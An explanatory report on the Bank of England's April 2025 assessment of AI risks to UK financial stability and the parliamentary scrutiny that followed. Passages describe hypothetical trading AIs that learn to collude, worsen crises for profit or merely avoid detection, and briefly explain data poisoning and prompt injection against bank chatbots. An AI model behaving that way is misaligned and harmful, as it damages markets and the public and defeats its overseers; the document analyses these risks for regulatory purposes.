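# The Bank of England's April 2025 report on artificial intelligence and financial stability

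## How the Bank of England came to study AI, up to April 2025

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) is a report on artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK financial system. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) issued it on 9 April 2025 as part of a series that covers one topic at a time. The committee described four routes by which wider use of AI could spread problems from individual firms to the wider financial system: lending and insurance decisions, trading, dependence on a few technology suppliers, and cyberattacks. It proposed no new rules, but planned to monitor how firms use AI and decide later whether to do more.

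US tariff announcements on 2 April 2025 had sent share prices down sharply just before the Financial Policy Committee met, and AI was not its main concern. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings on 4 and 8 April* (2025) lists the AI report eleventh among its twelve headline points.

### The committee and its powers

The UK set up the FPC after the 2008 financial crisis, and in response to it, to find and reduce systemic risk. This is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer provide the services that households and businesses depend on. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Strategy* (2023) lists those services as payments, the channelling of savings into investment, and insurance.

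The committee works mostly through other bodies. On specific matters it can direct the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct and markets. It can also send either regulator a "comply or explain" recommendation, which requires the regulator to act or explain why it won't. It can make recommendations to anyone else too, including advising the Treasury to bring new kinds of firm under regulation. The power to recommend already matters for AI. In 2021 the committee called for further measures on suppliers that many financial firms share, and a 2023 Act created a regime for such "critical third parties".

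The PRA's work is microprudential, meaning that it looks after the soundness of individual firms, while the FPC's macroprudential work looks after the stability of the whole system. A system can fail even when each firm in it is prudently run. Suppose a pension fund has borrowed to buy government bonds, and bond prices fall. Its lender asks for more collateral, so the fund prudently sells some bonds to raise cash. If hundreds of funds do this in the same week, prices fall further, lenders ask for more collateral, and the funds have to sell more. Economists call this a fire sale. The UK had one in gilts (UK government bonds) in autumn 2022, and the Bank intervened by buying gilts. In the AI report, the FPC attributed such failures to firms lacking the information or incentive to account for their effect on the system.

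### A rehearsal of firms selling together

In June 2023 the Bank began the system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise to see how such a shock would play out across several markets at once. The Bank of England (2024) described it as the first of its kind anywhere. About 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses took part. The Bank gave them an imaginary geopolitical crisis lasting ten working days, in which gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points and a mid-sized hedge fund failed. Each participant wrote down what it would do. The Bank added up the answers, made the scenario worse to reflect their combined effect, and asked again.

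Funds, insurers and pension schemes had to meet about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for extra collateral on loans and derivatives. The gilt market only just coped, and the sterling corporate bond market could not absorb all the selling. Pension schemes, insurers, funds and banks all wanted to sell in the first few days, and the banks that normally buy soon held as many bonds as they were willing to. That left about £3 billion of sell orders without a buyer, and still about £2 billion after prices had fallen further in the second round. Most of the sellers needed cash or wanted to reduce risk quickly, so lower prices did little to deter them.

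Firms also misjudged how others would act. More than half of the fund managers counted on borrowing more against their bonds in an emergency, but over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more.

The exercise is good evidence that sensible decisions by separate firms can make a shock worse. It is weaker evidence for a full fire sale, because the Bank did not find that falling corporate bond prices set off significant further selling. The result also depended on firms' positions on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were then net lenders in the gilt repo market (short-term loans secured on gilts), but a year later they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that, with hedge funds in that later position, the same shock and a 10% cut in bank lending to them could more than double the gilt sales.

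The scenario did not involve AI, but the Bank noticed that many firms measure risk in similar ways, which could lead them to act alike. If firms also came to use the same AI models, they would have one more reason to sell at the same time.

### From a discussion paper to "Val" and "Flo"

The Bank's work on AI began with individual firms. In 2022 the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published a discussion paper, DP5/22, on how their existing rules applied to AI, and they summarised the replies in October 2023. Their approach was "technology-agnostic", meaning that a firm must manage its models, data and suppliers properly whatever technology it uses. According to *AI's financial stability challenges*, an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, the regulators thought this framework had worked well for AI but would keep it under review.

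In a later speech, *Engaging with the machine*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, reported that many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to using AI responsibly (Breeden, 2024). But they said that the Bank's principles for managing model risk might not ensure that a firm understands a model it has bought, and that there were no clear, widely applicable standards for training data. Most wanted guidance on what "reasonable steps" a senior manager should take regarding AI, and most were wary of making one named manager responsible for it.

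None of this dealt with what happens when many firms' models interact in a market. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, discussed this at the University of Exeter in May 2024. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) stressed that the views were his own and that he was offering a thought experiment, not describing anything he saw in markets at the time. He asked what would follow if neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data, chose and carried out trades by themselves.

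Such programs can go wrong by failing at their task. Researchers showed in 2014 that a change to a photograph of a panda, too small for a person to notice, could make a network label it a gibbon with great confidence. Hall worried that a tiny move in prices might flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell" in the same way, and that no human could tell whether the flip was a mistake or an insight. Programs can also succeed at the wrong task, like the imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the universe making them. A trading program's task is to make money rather than to keep the market stable, which is what the public needs.

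Hall then imagined two traders. One, "Val", works out what assets are really worth, buys the underpriced ones and sells the overpriced ones. Because Val takes in more data than any person, it earns more, and investors move their money to it. Human traders run out of capital and leave, as Hall had seen happen in trading on economic data releases. Prices become more accurate, but with so much money chasing the same opportunities, traders need more leverage (more borrowing relative to their own capital) to keep returns up, so a surprise does more damage. Hall had lived through something similar in the 1990s, when the hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel prize winners, was the envy of the industry. The Russian crisis of 1998 nearly destroyed it, and the US Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

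The argument depends on whether the machines would be alike. Hall accepted that networks trained on different data, or for different time horizons, could form a market as varied as the human one, and he thought AI might well add variety at first. But once the industry has settled on the best set-up and models can absorb all the available data, he argued, nobody has a reason to pay for a different kind. Human traders differ partly because each can take in only so much information, and a market of people who disagree copes better with surprises. Hall called this his intuition, and he supported it with an economic argument and a historical parallel but no measurements.

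Hall's second trader, a program called "Flo", ignores what assets are worth and predicts what other traders will do. If Flo learns alongside similar programs, it may find that collusion is profitable. Traders who meet repeatedly can punish anyone who competes too hard, so holding back can become more profitable even without an agreement. Hall did have some evidence for this. In simulations by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, AI traders in some settings made almost as much as a full cartel would, while prices became less informative and the market less liquid. Flo might also learn that it earns most in a crisis. It would then have an incentive to make a shock worse, and its managers might see no sign of this in normal conditions.

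Hall mostly proposed controls that any trading desk would use: long testing, loss limits, a kill switch, and a manager responsible for what the program does. He took others from AI safety research. Firms could train a model on the regulators' rulebook, much as the AI company Anthropic had trained a model to follow a written "constitution". Stress tests could look for hidden goals and check whether a model has compliance as a goal or only avoids getting caught.

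### Breeden, the IMF and the Financial Stability Board

In her speech in Hong Kong on 31 October 2024, Breeden repeated both of Hall's worries, crowded trades and programs that profit from turmoil. She did not think the Bank needed new rules yet, but she said timing mattered because regulators struggle to deal with a risk once everybody uses the technology. She also saw a gap in the critical third parties regime, which guards against a supplier breaking down. A bank that buys an AI model must also vouch for the model's quality, which is hard if the bank cannot look inside it. Regulators might one day have to place requirements directly on the model makers. She announced a consortium of firms and AI experts to advise the Bank, and promised the FPC assessment that appeared the following April.

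The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had devoted a chapter of its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* to AI in capital markets. Its staff found that most market participants were quite uncomfortable with AI trading without human oversight, and that exchange-traded funds run by AI held less than $1 billion. The IMF therefore expected large changes to come in the medium to long term, and thought AI might make markets safer by improving risk management. It still advised authorities to review circuit breakers (automatic trading halts) and margin rules, and to collect more data on large traders outside the banks. The traders' reluctance makes Hall's scenario less likely in the short run, but if he is right about competition, it matters little in the long run, because firms that keep humans in charge would lose money to firms that don't.

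The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions are not binding. It published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* on 14 November 2024. In its announcement, the FSB (2024) highlighted four weaknesses that AI could aggravate: dependence on outside suppliers, market correlations, cyber risk and model risk. The FPC's four areas of concern match these almost one for one, so the committee was working from a list that its international peers already shared.

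### What firms reported in 2024

For evidence about the UK, the committee relied on the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the third in a series of surveys that began in 2019. The survey covered 118 firms: 50 UK banks, 19 insurers, 18 international banks, and 31 others in non-bank lending, investment, payments and market infrastructure. Firms reported on their own systems. The results mostly count "use cases", so a minor office tool counts the same as a program that prices loans. Firms rated 62% of their use cases as low importance.

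Three-quarters of the firms already used AI, up from 58% in 2022, and another 10% planned to within three years. Outside suppliers had done most of the development or deployment in a third of use cases, up from 17% in 2022. When firms named their main suppliers, the top three in each category accounted for 73% of mentions for cloud, 44% for models (up from 18%) and 33% for data. These shares are a rough guide to how much the system would suffer if one supplier failed.

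Of the use cases, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. 46% of firms said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, mainly because of models bought from outside, while 34% said they had a complete understanding. The committee cited all of these figures except the 34%, rounding the 46% to "around half". Breeden gave two more figures relevant to Hall's argument: 11% of firms, or about 13, used AI for algorithmic trading, and 16% used it to assess credit risk.

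These findings describe 2024, before the 2026 edition of the survey. The Bank and the FCA defined AI broadly enough to include long-established machine learning, so the findings cover more older technology than one might expect. The most common type of model was gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision trees and accounted for 32% of use cases. Transformers, the design behind large language models such as those in ChatGPT, accounted for 10%.

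### What the committee thought was new

The committee's case for treating advanced AI differently drew on Breeden's speech. Unlike a conventional risk model, which changes only when someone revises it, an advanced AI model can keep learning from new data, so the model a firm uses may come to differ from the one it tested. This was still rare in 2024, when automation with such models made up 2% of use cases. The language models that firms rent usually come already trained, and they change mainly when the supplier releases a new version.

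Explaining a model's output was the more immediate difficulty. Breeden gave the example of a model that rates subprime mortgages as low-risk. The bank using it has to decide whether the rating reflects a real pattern or an error, and may have no good way to find out. The committee thought the danger would grow if firms went from using AI as an assistant to letting it act alone.

Advanced models also depend on far more data than earlier ones, often from many sources, and a firm can hardly check all of it for mistakes or bias. In the 2024 survey, four of the five risks that firms rated highest concerned data.

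## The four scenarios in the report

The committee's main worry was that many firms could come to depend on the same model, data or supplier, so that one fault or shock would hit them all at once. Its four scenarios fill about seven pages of the Bank of England's report. They are qualitative, with no probabilities, dates or loss estimates, and the committee stressed how uncertain the future of AI was. It also mentioned some slower effects without working through them. For example, AI could undermine a whole industry's business model and leave banks with loans to companies that can no longer repay.

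### Lending and insurance

A bank decides whom to lend to, and at what interest rate, by estimating how likely each borrower is to default. By 2025 some UK lenders were using AI, including established methods such as gradient boosting, to screen and score applications, set prices and decide how much to put aside for losses. The committee thought the use of AI in credit risk was still at an early stage overall. Insurers were further ahead and widely used AI models for pricing and underwriting.

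The scenario starts with an unnoticed mistake in an open-source model component (code that anyone may copy) or a data library that many firms use. Suppose the mistake makes a certain kind of borrower look safer than they are. Every bank that uses the component then lends too much to these borrowers and charges them too little interest. Nothing looks wrong at first, because loans take time to go bad and each bank's interest rates are similar to its competitors'. When the borrowers default, the banks all take losses together and cut back their lending, so households and businesses unconnected to the mistake find it harder to borrow. People may also lose confidence in banks generally, including those that never used the component.

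The Bank of England's committee compared this with 2008, when a debt bubble grew partly because the financial industry collectively mispriced risks it had repackaged through securitisation (bundling loans and selling claims on them). The comparison is good evidence that a shared misjudgement can do enormous damage, but weaker evidence about AI, since banks mispriced mortgages together without it. For AI to make matters worse, firms would have to share more components than they already do, or the errors would have to be harder to spot. Harder-to-spot errors seem plausible, because nearly half of the firms in the 2024 survey only partly understood their AI. But the scenario depends heavily on how many lenders share any given component, and the committee had no figures on that.

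Households could also suffer more directly. A biased or badly calibrated model might refuse credit or insurance to people who should get it, and if most firms use the same model, those people can't simply go elsewhere. Courts or regulators might later make the firms pay compensation, and it may be unclear who is liable for a model's decision. Something similar happened in the UK without AI between 1990 and 2010, when many banks mis-sold payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost a job. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the Bank's own staff, cites this as a case of similar processes failing in the same way at many firms. The fines and compensation cost many of them heavily.

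AI may, however, help firms judge risk better. The committee expected that lenders with more kinds of data could finance creditworthy small businesses that now struggle to borrow, and that insurers could fit their products more closely to each customer. Better estimates should mean fewer losses in ordinary times, but they don't remove systemic risk. That risk depends on whether banks' errors coincide as well as on their size, so ten banks with different and slightly worse models may be safer as a group than ten that share a good one.

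### Similar models, similar positions

In markets, the committee was concerned about correlated positions, where many participants hold similar assets and buy or sell them at the same time. AI could cause this if traders use the same few open-source or purchased models, train their own models on the same data, or independently settle on very similar designs. When the IMF asked market participants what could go wrong with generative AI in capital markets, they put herding and market concentration first.

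Markets had a mild episode of this kind in August 2024, apparently with no contribution from AI. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 19 September 2024* (2024) describes how weak US jobs figures and a change in interest rates led investors to unwind a popular trade, in which they borrowed cheaply in yen to buy other assets. Investors in other common trades cut back too, which amplified the price swings. Government bond markets kept working, and most prices soon recovered, largely because the next economic news was good. The committee thought that worse news or broader selling might have spread the trouble to government bond markets.

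Similar positions are most dangerous when investors have borrowed to build them. A fund that buys £100 million of assets with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of borrowed money has a leverage of 10 (assets divided by capital). Even a small loss can force it to sell.

The following example uses invented numbers and does not appear in the Bank's report. Twenty funds like this one hold the same asset, and each keeps its leverage at 10, much as the banks do in the model in *Market Efficient Portfolios in a Systemic Economy* (2020). Every £100 million of sales lowers the asset's price by 0.5%. Real markets are less regular, but researchers usually assume that prices fall in proportion to sales, as *Reconstruction methods for networks* (2018) explains.

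Now the price falls by 1%. Each fund has assets worth £99 million and still owes £90 million, so its capital has shrunk to £9 million and its leverage has risen to 11. To get back to 10, it can hold only £90 million of assets, so it sells £9 million and repays debt with the proceeds. The twenty funds together sell £180 million, which lowers the price by another 0.9%. That costs each fund a further £0.81 million and leads to a second round of sales, totalling about £146 million. Each round is smaller than the last, and by the time the sales stop, the price has fallen by about 4% and each fund has lost about a third of its capital.

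If only two funds hold the asset, they sell £18 million in the first round and the price falls by a further 0.09%. The selling then gradually stops, and the price falls by about 1.1% in total. Each fund has the same assets, debt and rule as before, so a supervisor who examined the funds one at a time could not tell the dangerous case from the harmless one.

The example leaves out investors who look for bargains when prices fall, and whose buying can stop the process early. But in the Bank of England's 2023–24 exercise, such buyers came into the sterling corporate bond market only slowly. If bond markets stop working properly, the government and companies pay more to borrow, or can't borrow at all for a while. Household borrowing is affected too, because lenders use government bond yields as a benchmark for other loans.

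The committee named two ways AI might make fire sales less likely. First, better use of data could improve risk management, so that fewer leveraged firms are unprepared for price moves. If the twenty funds had kept their leverage at 5, each would have sold £4 million in the first round instead of £9 million, and the further price fall would have been 0.4%. Second, the committee repeated a point from the Financial Stability Board that AI could let investment managers offer more customised portfolios, so that clients hold more varied assets. This would move the market towards the case with two funds, but it would help less if a single model determined when to sell all the portfolios.

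In September 2024 the committee had called the likelihood of these market scenarios "uncertain and debated", and it remained so. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that early evidence on whether AI agents herd is mixed.

### Models that profit from trouble

The committee also discussed the other worry in Hall's 2024 speech, that trading programs like "Flo" might learn to make a crisis worse or to collude. For example, a program might learn that another fund has to sell whenever a price drops below a certain level, and then sell first to push the price down to that level.

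UK rules already prohibit market manipulation, and a regime for senior managers makes named individuals accountable for their firms' conduct. But enforcing these rules requires somebody to recognise the manipulation. That could be difficult if a firm can't explain why its model made a trade, and harder still if the pattern only emerges from several firms' models interacting.

In April 2025 this scenario still lay in the future. For Box A of the report, the Bank talked to market contacts about principal trading firms, which include high-frequency traders, and hedge funds that trade by systematic rules. These firms had used statistical methods for decades and had moved on to decision trees and neural networks, mostly to predict prices. They generally built the more complex models into rules-based systems with a person involved. Hall had cited a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM, which similarly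 found that proprietary traders in the Netherlands used machine learning widely, but mainly in the form of simple regressions.

Firms were experimenting with autonomous trading but had not got further, for reasons given in Box A. Predicting a price is a well-defined problem with a clear measure of success. A model that trades by itself also has to decide when to buy and how much, respond to other traders as they react, fit each trade into the firm's overall risk, and stay within the law. This takes far more good data, and many markets don't have enough. A neural network may then behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those it trained on, such as a sudden rise in volatility. It may also fit the historical data too closely and do well in tests on past prices but badly in live trading.

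A firm that let such a model trade without constraints could lose a lot of money, and its risk managers might not understand why the model had taken its positions. The model might also break market abuse rules, and the managers would have to deal with the consequences. Trading firms therefore had their own reasons to be careful. It is uncertain how long this caution will last. The Bank thought that these firms might use neural networks more in the long run, and the committee noted an IMF finding that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now related to AI.

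Box A also gives some reason to doubt the herding scenario, at least for these firms. They mostly built their models in-house, so they were unlikely to herd because of a shared purchased model. No single technique generally outperformed the others either, so there was not yet a best design for everyone to adopt, which Hall's argument requires. Box A's examples of markets with plentiful data are shares, currencies and exchange-traded derivatives, and they don't include sterling corporate bonds, which fared worst in the Bank's exercise. Shared models may be a more realistic problem among investment managers, some of whom had begun to use generative AI to find new strategies. But Box A relies on conversations, with no count of firms or trades, and firms have an interest in keeping their best methods secret.

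### When a supplier fails

Few companies can afford to build the largest AI models, so financial firms generally rent them. Even a bank that builds its own model may depend on a cloud company to run it and on outside suppliers for the data. In the committee's third scenario, many firms rely on a few outside models to serve their customers, and one or more of these models stops working. The firms can't switch suppliers quickly, and time-critical payments don't go through.

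Adeney and colleagues explain how such an outage could spread. Employers can't pay salaries, and businesses run short of cash. Banks count on incoming payments to fund their outgoing ones, so a bank that can't send money leaves other banks short. Adeney and colleagues cite a study by Kotidis and Schreft (2022) of a US case in which a cyberattack on a technology supplier prevented several banks from sending payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system. Other banks received less money than they expected and had to draw on reserves or borrow, which kept the shortage from spreading.

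The committee's own precedent was the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the cybersecurity company crashed about 8.5 million Microsoft Windows devices worldwide, including some at UK high street banks. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage*, a review of how firms coped, reports that the impact varied from firm to firm, that no part of the financial sector suffered more than the others, and that there was "minimal consumer harm". Some of the affected firms provided services to other regulated firms, which made the disruption worse.

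The CrowdStrike outage is therefore strong evidence that one supplier's mistake can hit many financial firms at once, but the company fixed the problem too quickly for the outage to show that such a mistake can destabilise the system. A day earlier, CHAPS, the UK's high-value payment system, stopped settling payments for four hours because of a fault at Swift, the messaging network it relies on. That outage is a closer precedent for the payments part of the scenario. All the payments still went through by the end of the day, which is the committee's limit for critical payments.

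An AI failure could be harder to handle than either of these. Banks can sometimes process payments by hand when a system breaks, but only if they still employ people who know how. A faulty AI model may also be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because it may go on producing plausible but wrong answers.

The benefits here are productivity gains and access to technology that most firms could never build themselves. The committee also noted that the wide availability of open-source models could keep a few suppliers from dominating the market. But in the lending scenario, the problem starts with a shared open-source component. A bank that runs its own copy of an open-source model no longer depends on the supplier's servers, but its copy has the same flaws as every other bank's.

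### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks worried the industry before AI became a major part of the problem. In each of the Bank's Systemic Risk Surveys from 2022 to the first half of 2024, more than 70% of respondents named them as a risk to the UK financial system. The committee expected AI to let attackers work on a larger scale and with more sophistication. Fraudsters could use deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video) and personalised messages to trick employees or customers into handing over money.

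Firms' own AI systems also give attackers new targets. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model learns something false. In prompt injection, an attacker feeds a model manipulative instructions, for instance to make a bank's customer chatbot reveal confidential information.

Most such attacks would harm one firm and its customers. The committee saw a risk to the whole system if many important firms used AI models with the same weakness, because an attack that worked on one firm could then work on all of them. Firms' attempts to protect themselves can also spread disruption. In November 2023 ransomware hit ICBC Financial Services, a US broker-dealer, which then disconnected from the bank BNY Mellon. According to Adeney and colleagues, the attack did not spread to other firms, but the broker lost access to the electronic settlement platform for US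 government bonds and its clients had to send their trades elsewhere. They could because the market offered several other ways to trade.

Disconnecting is sensible for a single firm, just as selling is sensible for a single fund in a fire sale. But if many large firms disconnected from each other at once, payments and trading could stop even though most of their computers still worked normally.

Corrupted data may be the hardest damage to repair. In the Bank's 2022 cyber stress test, firms that had lost confidence in their data could not always make critical payments by the end of the day, and forcing them through might have made matters worse. The test did not concern AI training data, but a bank with a poisoned model would have a similar problem. It would have to identify the model's wrong decisions before it could trust the model or its own records again.

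AI should also help defenders, by detecting malicious software and suspicious transactions faster than people can. Firms in the 2024 survey expected these benefits to grow significantly over the following three years, but they also expected the cyber risks from AI to grow. The committee thought financial firms and attackers might enter an arms race, but did not predict which side would gain more.

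## What the committee proposed and how it was received, April 2025 to 2026

For all four scenarios, the committee chose to watch how firms use AI and decide later whether to act. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings* (2025) for 4 and 8 April has six paragraphs on AI. The members agreed how to monitor the risks and agreed to publish the report, but they gave the regulators no direction and made no recommendation. At the same meetings, they did formally decide to keep the countercyclical buffer (extra capital that banks hold against bad times) at 2%.

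The committee gave uncertainty as its reason. Advanced AI was new and developing fast, nobody could tell how financial firms would end up using it, and its risks might change suddenly. A rule written for the AI of April 2025 could easily have addressed the wrong problem. The members also considered growth. In November 2024 the Chancellor had asked them to look for ways the financial system could contribute more to growth without becoming less stable, and they agreed that helping firms adopt AI safely was part of their role.

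### The monitoring plan

The plan relied mostly on information that the Bank and the regulators already gathered. The Bank of England listed the main sources for each scenario:

| Scenario | Sources in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Lending and insurance | AI survey answers on decisions such as underwriting; supervisors' contacts with firms |
| Trading | AI survey answers on trading decisions; conversations with traders and supervisors; data on volatility and positions; outside research |
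| Supplier failure | AI survey answers on outside suppliers; market shares of common AI providers; supervisors' contacts with firms |
| Cyberattacks | An industry taskforce on AI; supervisors' contacts with firms; a G7 group of cyber experts |

The AI Consortium, which Breeden had announced the previous October, would add to these sources once the Bank had set it up. The committee also wanted the next AI survey to get more replies from sectors that had sent few. Later, the committee might add other sources, such as reports of AI incidents, closer supervision of particular uses of AI in lending, and tests of how firms would cope with AI-enabled attacks. It might also run another system-wide exercise, like the one in 2023–24, to study the combined effect of firms' AI.

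Incident reports could be the most useful addition for the lending scenario. Each firm answers the survey about its own systems, so the Bank can't easily learn from it that twenty lenders share one faulty component. If several lenders reported the same odd result, the Bank might find the component before the loans went bad. The committee was interested in "near misses" as well as failures, but it did not commit to a reporting scheme.

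The committee also acknowledged that AI is unusually hard to monitor. Firms use it as one input among many in their internal processes, so its effects may not show up in market prices or in the usual measures of a firm's resilience.

The committee described changes that might require it to do more than monitor. If AI made firms' positions much more alike, or made firms more likely to sell into a falling market, the committee might adjust its existing work on the leverage of hedge funds and other non-banks. If firms came to depend more on the same models or suppliers, those suppliers might need a different kind of oversight. The committee stressed that such measures could be justified even if every firm was managing its own risks well enough.

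The committee gave no figure for any of these conditions. Its mortgage policy, by contrast, limits loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of new mortgages. The Bank of England recorded the share at 7.8% in April 2025, so anyone can see how close lenders are to the limit. A similar figure for herding would be hard to devise, but the committee could have set one for dependence on suppliers, because the AI survey already measured how often firms named the top three.

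### Headlines and first reactions

The Guardian and other news outlets led with the idea that AI models might create market crises for profit. The idea takes up one paragraph of the report and depends on firms giving advanced trading models more autonomy than they had in 2025. It does not appear in the executive summary or the record of the April meetings, which both use correlated positions as their example of what could go wrong in markets.

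The headlines accurately reported what the committee had written but gave a poor idea of its priorities. The committee was more worried about many firms using the same product than about a trading program deliberately causing a crash, which the headlines might have led readers to fear. Shared use of a product requires no harmful intent and is much closer to how firms already buy technology.

Law firms read the report as a sign of possible later regulation, which fits well with the committee's statement that monitoring would show whether and when further measures were needed. GlobalCapital, a trade publication on capital markets, called the Bank "reactive". That is a little unfair, since the committee published its concerns before anything had gone wrong, but it set no thresholds for action, so nobody outside the Bank could tell what would make it act.

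### The hearing in October 2025

Members of Parliament soon made a similar complaint. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, had begun its own inquiry in February 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). On 15 October it questioned Hall, Tom Mutton of the Bank, and two FCA executives, Jessica Rusu and David Geale.

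In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked the regulators whether they knew what they were looking for or were waiting for something to go wrong. Geale said the FCA's supervisors don't examine individual models. They expect a firm to know what results its model should produce and to check that it produces them, and they watch complaints and sales for signs of trouble. He did not think the FCA could spot a rogue piece of data itself. Mutton agreed that preventing every error was impossible. He thought supervisors should check that firms have sound controls and accountable managers and can recover when something fails.

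This approach should work for a faulty chatbot or a payments outage, because customers notice those quickly. It is less suited to the lending scenario, where customers who are mistakenly given loans that are too cheap have no reason to complain.

Hall explained why the FPC had made no recommendations about AI. It might make some if AI threatened the big institutions, a core market such as gilts, or a service such as payments. But firms and their own regulators were the first line of defence, and he called these dangers "hypothetical future worlds". The FPC did not think that the AI already in use posed a systemic risk. Mutton made a similar case from the 2024 survey, saying that firms rated roughly 70% of their uses as low-impact, although the survey's published figure was 62%.

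Rusu also cited lending as a reason to hold off on writing rules. Other jurisdictions had classed it as a high-risk use of AI, but the FCA had since seen many cases in which AI credit decisions left customers better off. She said that if the UK had written such a rule early, it would now be thinking about changing it.

The MP Chris Coghlan was not reassured. In 2007 he had audited an investment bank's models for collateralised debt obligations, securities built from bundles of other debts, and he told the witnesses he had had no idea what was in them. Hall replied that those models were based on the assumption that mortgages in different parts of the US would not default together. The institutions that lost heavily had not realised how much depended on that assumption. An AI model might contain an equally dangerous assumption that hardly matters in normal times. Firms could look for it with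 adversarial tests, which use AI techniques to find the conditions in which a model fails. Hall thought firms' exposure to such hidden assumptions was still tiny, but that finding them would matter more as that exposure grew.

Adversarial tests are less useful against herding, because a trader like Hall's "Val" could come to dominate the market without having any flaw to find. The Bank would need to know how varied the market's participants and their models were. Hall acknowledged that this was "quite hard for us to monitor", even though the committee's plan consisted of monitoring.

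John Grady, another MP, asked whether the Bank had done any contingency planning for a market crash driven by AI. Hall answered that the system-wide exercise had not covered AI but that a future one definitely could. Such an exercise would need a different design, because in 2023–24 the Bank asked firms what they would do in a crisis, and a firm that lets a model decide may not know until it runs the model.

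The MPs also asked about dependence on US technology companies. Bobby Dean cited a figure that 90% of UK banks rely on AI from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and worried about a US president willing to use economic power. Mutton said a supplier's importance to the UK mattered more than its location. He added that AI models, data and cloud computing tend to come as a package and are hard to separate. The Treasury decides which suppliers count as critical third parties, and it had not yet named any.

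### The "wait and see" charge

The Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. The MPs accused the regulators of a "wait-and-see approach". In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, they wrote that the public and the financial system faced "potential serious harm" because regulators were not doing enough.

The MPs made three main demands. The FCA should publish guidance on how its rules apply to AI and on when senior managers are accountable for harm that AI causes. The Bank and the FCA should run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. If the Treasury was slow, the MPs wanted the FPC to use its power to make recommendations.

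The law firm HFW noted in *AI in financial services* that the Treasury Committee cannot impose legal obligations. It also found that the MPs' conclusion partly conflicted with the views of industry bodies. This disagreement is only weak evidence against the conclusion, because firms have an interest in lighter regulation.

The Bank replied in a letter dated 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. In it, Breeden (2026) rejected the description "wait and see" and set out what the Bank had been doing. The PRA had made AI one of its supervisory priorities for 2026 and planned to build on its 2023 principles for managing model risk. Late in 2025 it had held three roundtables with banks and insurers on what was holding back their use of AI, and two with chief risk officers on how the 2023 principles apply to AI.

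An industry taskforce supported by the Bank had published two cyberattack scenarios for firms to test themselves against and a review of existing guidance. It had also finished a "shared responsibility model", which sets out how AI suppliers and their financial customers divide the work of securing a system. The FPC had mentioned this model in April 2025, when it was still in development.

The AI Consortium had been running since May 2025. Its members were working on four subjects: dependence on a few model suppliers, the spread of AI into uses such as credit assessment and trading, the difficulty of explaining what generative AI does, and the possibility of AI speeding up contagion in markets. These subjects closely match the FPC's concerns. Breeden said the Consortium would publish a report during 2026.

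Breeden's list shows that the Bank had done a good deal of work, so the MPs were wrong about its effort. But they were largely right about the lack of new rules. Nearly everything on the list is research, discussion or voluntary guidance, and Breeden named no new requirement that the Bank had placed on firms because of AI since April 2025.

Whether the Bank was wise to hold back depends on how fast the risk grows and how fast regulators can respond. Breeden wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly". New rules can take years. The FPC asked for action on shared suppliers in 2021, Parliament passed the law in 2023, the regulators published their rules in November 2024, and in April 2026 the regime still covered no suppliers. If firms' use of AI in trading or lending grew quickly, a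 response on that timetable would come too late. Changes to guidance or supervision would be faster, so the Bank's position is easier to defend where existing powers are enough.

### Stress tests

Breeden agreed with the MPs that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable, but she did not promise a separate AI stress test. The Bank was instead working out a range of ways AI investment, development and adoption could affect the economy and core financial markets. It planned to use the results in its broader stress testing, including system-wide exercises. It was also working to include AI scenarios in its tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and operational failures.

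This only partly meets the MPs' demand. Their phrase "AI-driven market shocks" could cover a crash in AI companies' shares, which the Bank's analysis is well suited to studying. But such a crash could hurt a bank that uses no AI, so preparing for it reveals little about what happens when many firms rely on similar models. The cyber and operational tests are closer to the FPC's scenarios, since they could show how firms would manage if a supplier failed or an attacker used AI.

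To study herding, the Bank was developing simulations with foreign counterparts to find out when AI trading agents start to act alike. The work might also explore whether giving the agents different goals, which take public policy into account, would make them safer. Simulations can test conditions that have not yet occurred in real markets, but their results depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones firms use. All of this was still in progress when Breeden wrote.

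### Critical third parties

Breeden had less to report on suppliers. Treasury officials were still gathering the evidence they needed to designate any of them. The MPs had wanted the FPC to formally recommend faster action, but Breeden said only that it would continue to monitor the regime.

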